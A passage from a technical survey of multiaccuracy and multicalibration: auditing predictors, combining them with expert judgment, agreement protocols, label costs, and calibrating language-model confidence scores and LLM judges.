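where the covariance is over the cases in S. If ȳ is the average outcome in S, this covariance is the average of m(x) · (y − ȳ). So the condition says that predicting ȳ for everyone in S is multiaccurate there, with the models themselves as the tests. A multicalibrated predictor provides such sets, because inputs with the same prediction form one.

The expert's judgment ŷ, a number between 0 and 1, can then serve as one more test. Within each set, Alur and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts y from ŷ, and they prove that

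(squared error of the line) + 4 · Cov(y, ŷ)² ≤ (squared error of m) + 2α

for every m in the class. The proof compares both sides with Var(y), which is the squared error of predicting ȳ for everyone. Since m barely covaries with the outcome, its squared error is at least Var(y) − 2α. The line's squared error is Var(y) − Cov(y, ŷ)²/Var(ŷ), and no quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance above 1/4.

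Suppose half the patients in a set have a disease, and a doctor's yes-or-no answers are right for 70% of those with the disease and 70% of those without it. The covariance between the answers and the disease is 0.1, so these answers lower the squared error from 0.25 to 0.21. No model in the class can get a squared error below 0.25 − 2α.

A related theorem gives a way to test whether a model in the class could replace the expert. If some yes-or-no model in the class accounted for everything the expert's judgment reveals about the outcome in a set, the covariance there would be at most √(α/2). At α = 0.005, a covariance above 0.05 is therefore evidence that no model in the class can replace the expert. The expert may know a fact that is missing from the inputs, or may interpret the same inputs in a way the class can't express. The test shows that the expert has extra information only if the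 class contains everything an expert could feasibly compute from the inputs.

### Radiologists, photographs and emergency rooms

Alur and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays, using eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition. The models were trained on 224,316 X-rays and tested on another 500. Eight radiologists read the test images. The majority vote of five determined the labels, and the other three served as the experts.

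For atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, the radiologists and the models did about equally well overall. But all eight models predicted the condition for 148 patients, or 29.6% of the test set, so their answers don't distinguish who in this group had it. The three radiologists correctly cleared 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0% of the patients in the group without atelectasis.

The radiologists also missed some real cases. The reported rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the models were correct for 72% of all the patients. The three radiologists were correct for 72%, 66% and 72%. Replacing the models' answers with a radiologist's would therefore have gained almost no accuracy.

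The benefit is more accurate probabilities. When the first radiologist answered yes, 79% of the patients had the condition, and when the answer was no, 49% did. Using these two forecasts instead of 72% for everyone lowers the squared error in the group by about 8%. The gain is modest but useful for deciding whom to examine further.

The radiologists here had only the same X-rays as the models, so their advantage must have come from how they read the images. Some of it may also come from the labels, which other radiologists supplied. If radiologists share a habit, one radiologist's answers would predict the label even where the habit is mistaken. For two of the other four conditions in the dataset, at least two radiologists again outperformed the models on a sizable minority of patients. The results for the remaining two conditions looked similar, but there were too few data to be sure.

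In Alur and colleagues' other experiment, people did have information that the models lacked. They looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The models had only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. A predictor built from shallow regression trees was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human guessers. But among photographs to which the predictor gave similar scores, the human guesses still correlated with success, so they could be used to improve the predictor.

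Emergency physicians also have information that a risk score lacks. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), a follow-up to *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, examines the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk for patients with internal bleeding. For most values of the score, physicians' decisions still predicted which of the patients with that score would have an adverse event. The researchers had too little data to establish the stronger claim that physicians know something no algorithm could extract from the records.

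### Exchanging predictions until both sides agree

Alur and colleagues treat the expert's judgment as fixed, but a doctor might change their mind after seeing the model's forecast, and the doctor's response might justify changing the forecast. Collina and colleagues point out in their 2026 tutorial that no fixed rule for combining two predictions, such as averaging them, can guarantee an improvement on every distribution.

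*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) lets the model and the doctor respond to each other instead. For each day's new patient, the model gives a forecast, the doctor replies with another, the model updates its forecast, and so on until two consecutive forecasts differ by at most ε. Both then learn the outcome. They exchange only forecasts, so the doctor never has to describe what the examination revealed.

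The doctor and the model must each meet a requirement called conversation calibration. For example, on the days when the doctor answers 0.7 in the fourth round, just after the model forecasts 0.4, about 70% of the patients must turn out to have the condition. The same must hold for every round and every pair of consecutive forecasts, whichever side is replying.

If both sides satisfy this, they agree to within ε on all but a fraction δ of the days after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. As with multiaccuracy, this is because each correction lowers the squared error. Among days with the same pair of consecutive forecasts, the newer forecast equals the average outcome, so its average squared error is lower than the older one's by the square of their difference. While the two sides disagree by more than ε on a fraction δ of the days, each round lowers the average squared error by at least δε², which can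 happen at most 1/(ε²δ) times. The same argument shows that the final forecasts are, on average, at least as accurate as either side's initial ones.

For ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, which is too many for a doctor, although real conversations may end much sooner. If the two sides exchange recommended treatments instead of forecasts, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds. Agreement then means that each side expects the other's recommendation to be within ε of the best option.

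The result extends a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976, which says that two perfectly rational people with the same prior beliefs must reach the same conclusion once each one's conclusion is common knowledge. In 2005, Scott Aaronson proved that such people reach approximate agreement within on the order of 1/(ε²δ) rounds. Conversation calibration is a much weaker requirement than perfect rationality. Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that makes any model satisfy it, whoever the model talks to, but there is no such algorithm for the doctor. The result also assumes that both parties act in good faith, as do many schemes for debate between language models.

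The two sides can agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose the doctor knows one random bit about each patient, the model knows another, and the patient is ill exactly when the bits differ. Either bit alone doesn't help predict illness, so both sides forecast 1/2 and agree immediately, although the two bits together determine the outcome.

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions that together rule this out. First, on the days that share a given pair of consecutive forecasts, each side's forecasts must be at least as accurate as any model in a chosen class that uses only that side's information. This is stricter than calibration. Second, whenever a model in the joint class, which uses both sides' information, beats a constant prediction, some model that uses only one side's information must also beat it, at least slightly. The final forecasts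 are then about as accurate as the best model in the joint class. Linear models meet the second condition because if a weighted sum of both sides' features correlates with the outcome, at least one side's part of the sum must too.

The two random bits violate this condition, and exchanging forecasts would not help. But an auditor who had both bits would find the error with a test that equals 1 when the bits differ and −1 when they match. An auditor with private information therefore gains from having the predictor's inputs as well as its forecasts.

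## How strong a multiaccuracy certificate is (2025–2026)

A client with a certificate still has to decide whether the predictions are worth using. Casacuberta and colleagues made this question precise by asking whether every multiaccurate predictor allows us to predict the labels well if some test in C does. They measure the quality of a function h, with values between −1 and 1, by its correlation with the labels, E[h(x) · (2y − 1)]. For a rule that always answers +1 or −1 and is right a fraction a of the time, this is 2a − 1, so guessing scores 0, a rule that is right 75% of the time scores 1/2, and a perfect rule scores 1.

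The answer is no, even if a test in C has a correlation of 1/2.

### A confident predictor with no information

Suppose three facts about an applicant are independent and equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable, and the applicant repays exactly when at least two are favorable. The predictor uses this rule but mistakes favorable for unfavorable, and vice versa, on the third fact. The auditor can use any test based on the first two facts.

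This predictor passes the audit even at α = 0. Whatever the first two facts are, the third is equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable, so reading it backwards leaves the average forecast unchanged. But when the first two facts differ, the third determines the outcome, so the predictor is always wrong. It is right only when the first two agree, because the third then doesn't affect the outcome.

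Half of the applicants with a forecast of 1 repay, and so do half of those with a forecast of 0, so no rule that uses only the forecast can predict repayment better than a coin toss. But a test in C that uses only the first fact is right 75% of the time. The predictor's squared error is 0.5, twice the error of forecasting 1/2 for everyone.

The example works because the third fact looks random to every test in C. Casacuberta and colleagues show that almost any test class has the same weakness. They combine a test from C that equals +1 for half of the population with a hidden pattern of +1s and −1s that no test in C can predict better than chance. This gives four equally common kinds of applicant:

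| Test | Hidden pattern | True chance of repaying | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| +1 | −1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Applicants for whom the test is +1 have an average chance of repaying of 0.75 and an average forecast of 0.75. For the others, both averages are 0.25. The forecast is always off by 1/2, in a direction set by the hidden pattern, so no test in C correlates with the error. But half of the applicants who share any one of the three forecasts repay, so the forecast alone again gives no information about who will repay.

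A richer test class doesn't solve this, because if one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography assumes, some easily computed patterns look random to every polynomial-time test.

This can happen in practice only if the forecasts depend on the hidden pattern. Corrections are unlikely to introduce that dependence, because they are built from functions the auditor found, and the auditor can't detect the pattern. But a strong predictor may already use many patterns that a small auditor can't detect, and passing the audit doesn't show that it uses them correctly.

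The client can recover some information about the labels by using the inputs as well as the forecasts. Casacuberta and colleagues suggest fitting a weighted sum of tests from C to 2f(x) − 1. This takes no new labels, because the targets come from the predictor, which the client can query freely. If the sum fits noticeably better than zero, and α times the total weight on the tests is small, then the sum also correlates with the true labels. The fit discards the part of the forecasts that the audit could not check. In the example with three facts, this leaves the average of the first two, which has a correlation of 1/2 with the labels. However, finding a good sum can be a hard search problem.

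### When the best test is better than 75%

Multiaccuracy does guarantee some accuracy when a test's correlation with the labels is above 1/2. Suppose a test is right for 90% of applicants and the predictor returns only 0 or 1. At α = 0, multiaccuracy means that the test has the same correlation with the forecasts as with the labels, so the test and the forecasts also agree on 90% of applicants. The forecasts are therefore wrong for at most 10% + 10% = 20% of applicants.

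In general, if some test has correlation ρ with the labels, the correlation of 2f(x) − 1 with the labels is at least

2ρ − 1 − 2α

The test in the example has ρ = 0.8, which guarantees 0.6 for the predictor. The guarantee falls to zero at ρ = 1/2, and the predictor that gets the third fact wrong shows that no better guarantee is possible at that value.

Proposition 1 of Kim and colleagues is essentially the same result. Its bound on errors is twice as large because it applies to forecasts rounded to 0 or 1.

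The certificate also depends on how weak a correlation the auditor can detect. If the auditor finds every correlation above some threshold, the client can reach a tolerance equal to that threshold. Casacuberta and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that in general no efficient method can use such an auditor to reach a tolerance below half the threshold.

In the construction, a secret key determines each test. On 80% of the inputs, the test encodes the key with an error-correcting code, and on the other 20% it is a pseudorandom function computed from the key. If a test's correlation with the labels is above 0.2, some of it must come from the coded inputs, so the auditor can decode the key and find the test. If the labels on the coded inputs are pure noise, the correlation is at most 0.2, and finding the test would require breaking the pseudorandom function, so running the auditor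 more often doesn't help.

### Why calibration repairs this

The predictors above are badly calibrated, since among people with a forecast of 1, half default. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that if a predictor is multiaccurate and also calibrated over the whole population, rounding its forecasts gives a rule at least as good as the best test in C, up to a small loss that depends on α.

The proof is short. Take α = 0 first. For any test c in C,

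E[c(x) · (2y − 1)] = E[c(x) · (2f(x) − 1)] ≤ E|2f(x) − 1|

The equality follows from multiaccuracy, which lets us replace y with f(x) in an average weighted by c. The inequality holds because c(x) is between −1 and 1. So if some test is informative, the forecasts must on average be some distance from 1/2.

Now let r(x) be the rounded forecast, +1 if f(x) is at least 1/2 and −1 otherwise. Then

E[r(x) · (2y − 1)] = E[r(x) · (2f(x) − 1)] = E|2f(x) − 1|

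The first equality holds by calibration, which lets us replace y with f(x) in any average whose weights depend only on the forecast. The correlation achieved by rounding therefore equals the upper bound for every test.

Neither calibration nor multiaccuracy is enough alone, since a useless forecast of 1/2 for everyone can be calibrated, and the predictor that shifts its forecast in the wrong direction in response to a fact is multiaccurate.

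With a tolerance of α on both properties, the rounded rule can fall short of the best yes-or-no test by up to 4α in correlation, or 2α in accuracy. At α = 0.05, if the best test is right 75% of the time, the rounded rule is right at least 65% of the time.

The proof uses calibration only for the single function r, so a client who needs only yes-or-no decisions doesn't need full calibration. The forecasts have to be right on average above 1/2 and, separately, below 1/2, which adds one test to the audit. Collina and colleagues make a similar point about decisions with more options. A doctor choosing among several treatments needs forecasts that are right on average over the patients for whom each treatment looks best, which takes one test per treatment.

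Multiaccuracy Boost comes close to adding this test by splitting the data according to whether the initial forecast is above 1/2. With this split, an auditor that can return a constant function would reject the predictor that uses the third fact in reverse. But the split is not updated as forecasts change, so the guarantee can stop holding once corrections move forecasts across 1/2.

Calibrated multiaccuracy is weaker than multicalibration. Suppose two groups of equal size each contain equal numbers of people with repayment forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7. In the first group, half of the people repay whichever forecast they have. In the second, 10% of those with a forecast of 0.3 repay and 90% of those with a forecast of 0.7 do. Over the whole population, the repayment rates are 30% and 70%, and the average forecast is right in each group. The predictor therefore satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy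 for these two groups, though its forecasts carry no information in the first and are too close to 50% in the second. Someone who makes decisions only about the first group would need multicalibration.

Adding calibration to multiaccuracy takes little extra computation. We can alternate calls to the auditor with recalibration steps, which replace each forecast with the observed frequency among the people who received it. Both steps lower the squared error, so they can't keep undoing each other forever. If the auditor returns functions whose correlation with the residual is at least β, the number of calls is of order 1/β², the same as for multiaccuracy alone. For multicalibration, Casacuberta and colleagues give order 1/(α²β⁴). When α and β are both 0.1, multicalibration takes about a million calls, ignoring constants, compared with about a hundred for multiaccuracy plus calibration.

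Calibration brings a similar gain in Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma, from complexity theory. If every moderately large circuit gets a yes-or-no function wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs, the lemma guarantees a set of inputs on which small circuits do hardly better than guessing. A multiaccurate predictor of the function yields such a set containing a fraction δ of the inputs. With calibration and a reweighted form of multiaccuracy, the fraction rises to 2δ, the largest possible. *On Learning, Fairness, and Complexity* (Casacuberta Puig, 2025) gives a more practical use, showing that a calibrated multiaccurate predictor is enough to build classifiers that decline to answer on some inputs, with those inputs chosen optimally both overall and within each group.

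### A result that seems to say the opposite

Blanc (2026) proves in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that multiaccuracy is equivalent to a form of agnostic learning. This seems to rule out a multiaccurate predictor that is no better than a coin toss.

Blanc studies learning from labels that an adversary has altered. Some test c in C gives the correct labels, +1 or −1, but the adversary can change them for up to a fraction η of the population. The learner sees only the altered labels and tries to recover c. The best error it can guarantee is 2η if it must give a fixed answer for each input, but it can achieve η if it may randomize its answers.

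To see why randomness helps, suppose that η = 0.1, that 20% of applicants have identical files, and that the adversary makes half of their labels +1 and half −1, so the correct label could be either. A learner that gives them all one label may mislabel the full 20%, while one that tosses a coin for each applicant mislabels 10% of all applicants on average, whichever label is correct.

A predictor f gives random answers if we draw +1 with probability f(x). Blanc's equivalence states that f is multiaccurate with tolerance α exactly when, for every test c in C,

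(disagreement between f's random answers and c) ≤ (disagreement between the labels and c) + α

Here C has to contain the negative of each of its tests. The proof only rearranges the definition of multiaccuracy.

Blanc measures error against the clean test c, while Casacuberta and colleagues measure it against the observed labels. In the example with three coin tosses, let c be the first fact. The labels and the forecasts each disagree with c for 25% of applicants, which satisfies Blanc's condition exactly. But these are different applicants, so the forecasts and the labels disagree with each other for half of all applicants.

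Which result applies depends on whether the labels are the truth. If C contains the truth and the labels are a corrupted copy of it, a multiaccurate predictor is as close to the truth as the corruption allows. If the labels are the truth, as with records of who repaid, being close to c helps little unless c is accurate. The predictor's disagreement with c and c's disagreement with the labels can then add up to an error of as much as 2η, which is again the 2ρ − 1 bound on correlation.

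### Predicting the predictor's own loss

Someone who is unsure about a forecast may care more about the likely size of its error than about its bias. The forecast itself implies an estimate of that error. A forecast of 0.8 has a squared loss of 0.04 if the applicant repays and 0.64 if they default. If the forecast is right, the expected loss is 0.16, or f(x)(1 − f(x)) in general. We can call this the self-estimate.

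*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) examines when a second model, called a loss predictor, can predict the loss better than the self-estimate does. Developers use loss predictors to decide which cases to label next, when to abstain, and when to send an input to a stronger model. Gollakota and colleagues define a loss predictor's advantage as the self-estimate's mean squared error in predicting the loss minus the loss predictor's. They prove that a loss predictor with a positive advantage reveals a multicalibration failure.

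This follows from an identity that holds whether y is 0 or 1:

(y − f)² − f(1 − f) = (1 − 2f) · (y − f)

The left side is the actual loss minus the self-estimate, so it is what a loss predictor L has to explain to improve on the self-estimate. The right side is the residual times a factor that depends only on the forecast. Any improvement must therefore correlate with the residual through the test

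c(x) = (L(x) − f(1 − f)) · (1 − 2f)

Theorem 4.1 makes this quantitative and covers every loss for which honest forecasts are optimal. Take a class of loss predictors and the class of tests built from them in this way. Then

½ · (largest advantage) ≤ (largest violation) ≤ √(largest advantage′)

where the last advantage is over a slightly larger class, which also contains blends of each loss predictor with the self-estimate. The first inequality comes from expanding the squares. The second is the correction argument once more. If a test finds a violation v, moving the self-estimate by v times L(x) − f(1 − f), with the appropriate sign, lowers its squared error by at least v².

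Suppose that every applicant has a forecast of 0.8, but 80% of the first half repay and only 60% of the second half do. The average loss is 0.16 in the first half, as the self-estimate implies, and 0.28 in the second. A model that predicts these two averages has an advantage of 0.5 · 0.12² = 0.0072. It differs from the self-estimate only on the second half, so it identifies that group. Because the forecast is above 1/2, a higher loss than expected means the forecast is too high. The violation on the group is 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1, twice a tolerance of 0.05, even though the advantage is small.

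This kind of audit can't detect errors in forecasts of 1/2. The factor 1 − 2f is zero there because the squared loss is 1/4 for either label. If a predictor forecasts 1/2 for everyone and everyone repays, its self-estimate of the loss is exactly right and no loss predictor can improve on it, though every forecast is too low by 0.5. The audit is also weak near 1/2, where the factor is small (0.1 at a forecast of 0.45). Cross-entropy has the same problem because it is also equal for both labels at 1/2. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses that fail at different forecasts, which requires losses that treat the two labels differently.

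### What the loss predictor can see

What an advantage reveals depends on the information that the loss predictor uses:

- If it sees only the forecast, an advantage reveals that f is miscalibrated.
- If it also sees the input, an advantage reveals a multicalibration failure.
- If it also sees a representation of the input, such as the values in a network's last layers, an advantage reveals a failure of a stronger condition, in which the tests can use that representation too.

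Plain multiaccuracy is not on this list, since its tests don't take the forecast as an input.

Gollakota and colleagues distinguish representations that f computes from those that come from elsewhere. A loss predictor large enough to run f could compute f's internal values from the input, so access to them only saves computation, but an outside representation can add information. An early experiment on this choice compared autoencoder features with the face classifier's own layers.

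The theorem also applies to networks with two outputs, one for the prediction and one for the expected loss. The Segment Anything Model, a widely used system for outlining objects in images, similarly estimates the quality of its own outlines. If a classifier's loss output is much better than its self-estimate at the end of training, a simple function of the network's own features could find errors in the prediction output. A well-trained classifier should therefore gain little from the loss output, in line with the loss-minimization argument, though the output may still help during training by revealing errors that remain. Outlining objects is a different task from classification, and an outline may not imply any estimate of its own quality.

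### Credit defaults and bank marketing

Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on two standard datasets, Credit Default and Bank Marketing, following the design of Hansen and colleagues. They trained six types of predictor: naive Bayes, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks. For each, they trained four types of model to predict its squared loss from the input and the forecast. They compared the advantage of these models with the predictor's worst smoothed calibration error over 13 named groups in one dataset and 15 in the other.

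For all four types of loss predictor, the advantage was larger when the original predictor had a larger worst-group error. Gollakota and colleagues then looked at individual groups, using a neural network to predict the loss. For naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees, which were poorly calibrated overall, the advantage was larger in groups with more calibration error. For the other three types of predictor, the advantage was negligible in every group.

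This agrees with the theorem, but it is weaker evidence that loss prediction finds errors specific to groups. A predictor that is badly calibrated for everyone will usually have a high worst-group error, and a loss predictor can gain an advantage over it using only the forecast. This alone could produce the pattern across the six types of predictor. A comparison with loss predictors given only the forecast would distinguish the two explanations.

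The approach is practical because the audit becomes an ordinary regression. A client can compute the loss on each labelled case, fit any standard regression model to it, and check whether the model predicts the loss on fresh cases better than f(1 − f) does. If so, the difference between the two predictions shows which cases to examine.

### What each guarantee costs in labels

An audit needs labelled cases as well as computation. According to Collina and colleagues, about log|T|/α² labelled cases are enough to learn a predictor that passes every test in any finite set T, even if some tests use the forecast. For multiaccuracy, T is C, which gives the familiar log|C|/α². Adding the one test that makes rounded forecasts reliable hardly changes this number.

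Multicalibration costs more because it involves far more tests. Suppose the forecasts are limited to m values. Checking calibration within a group means checking every way of attaching +1 or −1 to those m values, since the errors at different forecasts might have any combination of signs. That makes 2^m tests for each group, and the logarithm of their total number is of order m + log|C|. To keep the rounding error below α, m has to be about 1/α. The rule then gives

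log|C|/α² + 1/α³

In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), Collina, Liu, Noarov and Roth prove that the 1/α³ sample requirement is unavoidable, even for predictors that may randomize their answers. Calibration over the whole population needs only about 1/α² samples, because a learner can satisfy it by predicting the overall average for everyone. Multicalibration also needs about 1/α² samples when the number of groups is fixed. It needs about 1/α³ when the number of groups grows as α shrinks, even if only as a large enough power of log(1/α).

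Calibrated multiaccuracy takes less computation than multicalibration, but for some time it was unclear whether it also needs fewer labels. Until November 2026, the best known methods for it needed about 1/α³ labels when C is of moderate size, no fewer than multicalibration. Lu and colleagues settled the question by proving that about 1/α^2.5 labels are enough for predictors that may randomize.

The saving comes from how Lu and colleagues round forecasts. Ordinary rounding to m values shifts forecasts by up to about 1/m. They instead round each forecast at random to one of the two neighboring values, with probabilities that keep the average the same. A forecast of 0.43 might become 0.4 with probability 0.7 and 0.5 with probability 0.3. This does not affect multiaccuracy. It does disturb calibration, but the errors from adjacent intervals have opposite signs and nearly cancel if the spacing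 of the values suits the distribution of forecasts. The remaining error is of order 1/m² instead of 1/m, so the method needs fewer values and therefore fewer tests and labels.

A randomized predictor can give the same file different forecasts on different days, which a lender may not want. For predictors with one fixed forecast per input, Lu and colleagues prove that the second term rises to (log|C|)^(1/3)/α^(8/3), and that this is also unavoidable when log|C| is between about log(1/α) and 1/α. They found this gap between fixed and randomized predictors surprising, because fixed predictors can achieve multicalibration with as few labels as randomized ones. Their method for fixed predictors can also take exponential time if implemented directly, while the randomized method is efficient.

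The table applies these formulas to the 63 million groups defined by the values of four out of 100 yes-or-no attributes. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the comparisons are more meaningful than the numbers.

| Guarantee | Labels at α = 0.05 | Labels at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | 7,200 | 180,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized forecasts | 9,000 | 280,000 |
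| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed forecasts | 14,900 | 740,000 |
| Multicalibration | 15,200 | 1,180,000 |

At α = 0.05, a client who needs fixed forecasts must collect almost as many labels for calibrated multiaccuracy as for multicalibration. The two label requirements become equal when log|C| reaches about 1/α, and here log|C| is 18 and 1/α is 20. At the stricter tolerance, calibrated multiaccuracy with randomized forecasts needs about a quarter as many labels as multicalibration.

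These figures are for yes-or-no outcomes. For k possible outcomes, Collina and colleagues put the number of labels multicalibration needs at 1/α^(k+1). At α = 0.05, that is about 8,000 labels for two outcomes and 160,000 for three, such as applicants repaying on time, repaying late or defaulting. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives a similar upper bound, 1/α^(k+2) + log|C|/α², for predictions that consist of k linked quantities instead of a single probability.

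## Small auditors applied to language models (2024–2026)

If someone can check a language model's free-text answers, an audit can treat each question and its answer together as the input x. The label y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the prediction f(x) is a confidence score, an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose a model answers questions about tax law with an average confidence of 0.9 and gets 60% of them right. The average residual y − f(x) on these questions is −0.3, so an audit would lower the scores.

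This corrects only the model's confidence. The model still gets 40% of the tax questions wrong, but a client who knows that can check those answers or ask an accountant instead.

Groups are harder to find in text than in loan applications, because text has no columns for age or occupation. To find them, researchers have clustered similar questions, used language models to annotate the text, and trained decision trees on numerical representations of it.

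### Confidence scores for small open models

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues began this line of work with *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). Their motivating example is a model whose confidence is right on average but too high for academic citations and too low for the capitals of US states. They got initial scores by asking a language model whether each answer was true and comparing the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". They formed groups by clustering the questions or by asking a language model about each prompt, such as whether it involves mathematics.

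Their simplest correction is a logistic regression on the initial score and the group memberships, which makes the score multiaccurate for those groups. They compared it with multicalibration and with methods that ignore groups, on six question sets and four open models with at most 13 billion parameters.

Most of the improvement came from rescaling the scores without using groups. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, this lowered the squared error from 0.305 to 0.228, and the logistic regression lowered it only slightly further, to 0.224. The initial scores were also worse than a constant forecast of 1/2, which has an error of exactly 0.25, on all six sets. On a set of mathematics problems, nearly every method ended at 0.173. A constant forecast would do equally well if the models solved 22% of the problems, so the corrected scores seem to have captured how often the models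 failed but not which problems they failed on.

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration never differed by more than about 0.003 in squared error, but multicalibration left less calibration error in each of 16 MMLU subject areas.

### MCGrad, an auditor that finds its own groups

At Meta, many engineers struggled to say which groups an audit should protect. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe an auditor that needs only a list of features. It uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. One round has four steps:

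1. Give the trees the features and the current prediction.
2. Fit the trees to lower the cross-entropy loss, and add their output to the log-odds of the prediction.
3. Multiply the log-odds by a fitted constant, usually close to 1.
4. Measure the loss on held-out data, and stop if it has not fallen.

If the first round doesn't help, the method returns the original predictor. The trees can split on both the features and the current prediction, so a single branch can pick out, for example, young self-employed applicants with forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7. The multicalibration result of Globus-Harris and Livni Navon requires trees that can do this.

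MCGrad's auditor is not always small. Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, starting from a logistic regression, and it ran for up to 35 rounds with up to 94 trees in each. It reduced a measure of the worst group's miscalibration by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the 2017 multicalibration algorithm. This is weak evidence about correcting strong predictors, because thousands of trees should beat a logistic regression on most large datasets.

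The results from Meta's own systems are better evidence. The 27 models tested on one platform were gradient-boosted trees that already used Platt scaling, which adjusts the log-odds using two fitted numbers. In live comparisons, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling for 24 of them, and the corrected versions replaced the originals. For the four models with exact figures, a measure of ranking quality rose by 1% to 33%. Platt scaling preserves the order of the predictions, so MCGrad must have used information in the features that the original models had not captured.

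On a second platform, MCGrad lowered the cross-entropy loss for 88.7% of 120 models and, in a later period, for 80.3% of 65 models. The median reduction was small, at 1.4% in the first period and 0.9% in the second, but the median calibration error fell by more than half in both. In the later period, calibration error rose by at least 26% for a tenth of the models. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly blamed data setup mistakes, such as drawing training and test cases from different populations.

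These results partly contradict Hansen and colleagues, who found that isotonic regression was often competitive and that multicalibration could reduce accuracy. Tax and colleagues did not include text data in their tests, but a later study did.

### Correcting a judge without naming its biases

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers a person would prefer, because human ratings are slow and expensive. These judges can favor the answer in a particular position, the longer answer, or answers from their own family of models. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each of these biases as an error on a group and uses MCGrad to correct them.

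The prediction f(x) is the judge's stated confidence that the first answer is better, and the label is the person's choice. The judge picks the first answer when f(x) is at least 1/2, so here a correction can change the verdict as well as the confidence.

The judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta. The same model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The trees received the judge's confidence and a compressed version of the difference between the two embeddings, but no labels for position, length or model family. The five datasets had between 709 and about 73,900 human comparisons. One dataset lacked information about model families, which left 14 combinations of dataset and bias.

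The method, called CallM, had the lowest calibration error in 11 of the 14 combinations. Its median reduction was 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best results from five existing approaches, counting the uncorrected judge as one, were 36%, 22% and 31%. One of these approaches asks the judge twice with the answers swapped and averages the results. Most of them don't train on human choices, whereas CallM trained on four-fifths of each dataset. CallM also beat ordinary calibration methods that used the same labels, which is a fairer comparison, in all 14 combinations.

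The paper's first theorem helps explain how the trees can correct a bias without being given a description of it. The theorem bounds the error left in a group, and one part of the bound is a product λφ, where λ measures how much of the judge's error the embeddings fail to capture and φ measures how much of the group membership they fail to capture. The product is small if either factor is small. The trees may therefore correct a bias towards long answers even if the embeddings don't show which answer is longer, provided that the embeddings capture the judge's error well.

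If the embeddings capture neither, some error can remain no matter how strict the audit is. Giving the trees the group memberships as extra features makes φ zero. In the experiments, this lowered the error for every bias on every dataset, and by an average of 32% for length, so naming a known bias is still worthwhile.

CallM also made the judge agree with people more often. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, and from 63% to 69% on the largest dataset. A second theorem explains when to expect this. Suppose the correction raises the judge's confidence from 0.4 to 0.6 on some comparisons, which reverses the verdict. If 60% of people do prefer the first answer in those cases, the new verdict is right 60% of the time and the old one was right 40% of the time, a gain of 0.2. In general,

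(gain in accuracy) ≥ E[|2f(x) − 1| over reversed verdicts] − (a term proportional to α)

where verdicts that stay the same count as zero. The proof requires the corrected confidence to be right on average among the reversed verdicts in each direction. An audit can check this by splitting the cases according to whether the initial and corrected predictions are above 1/2, which extends the split in Multiaccuracy Boost.

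The trees are tiny compared with the judge, but their inputs come from a network with 30 billion parameters. The judge's representations of the answers evidently contained information that its stated confidence didn't reflect, which the theory of loss prediction allows for. The correction also moves the judge towards the preferences of the people in the dataset, including any preference for long answers.

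### Looking for errors in the reasoning

Many recent models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses these steps to form groups. A language model answers questions about each chain of thought, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or checks a step independently.

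In one example, errors cancelled within a topic. Among answers about computer security with a corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right. But only 50.0% were right when the chain of thought included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Judging from the percentages, these groups contained only 34 and 53 answers, but a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the comparison was chosen in advance.

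The experiments used the open model Qwen3-8B and four sets of questions with known answers. The table gives the squared error of the confidence scores on held-out data.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Same for all groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
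| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Correcting all answers in the same way again gave most of the improvement, between 65% and 86% of the total. Groups mattered more than in the 2024 study, though. Using both kinds of group lowered the remaining error by another 18% to 26%, compared with about 2% for the earlier logistic regression on MMLU. Using reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics, even though the correction never used the topics, which may be because a model that sounds unsure is unreliable in much the same way whether the subject is nutrition or computer security.

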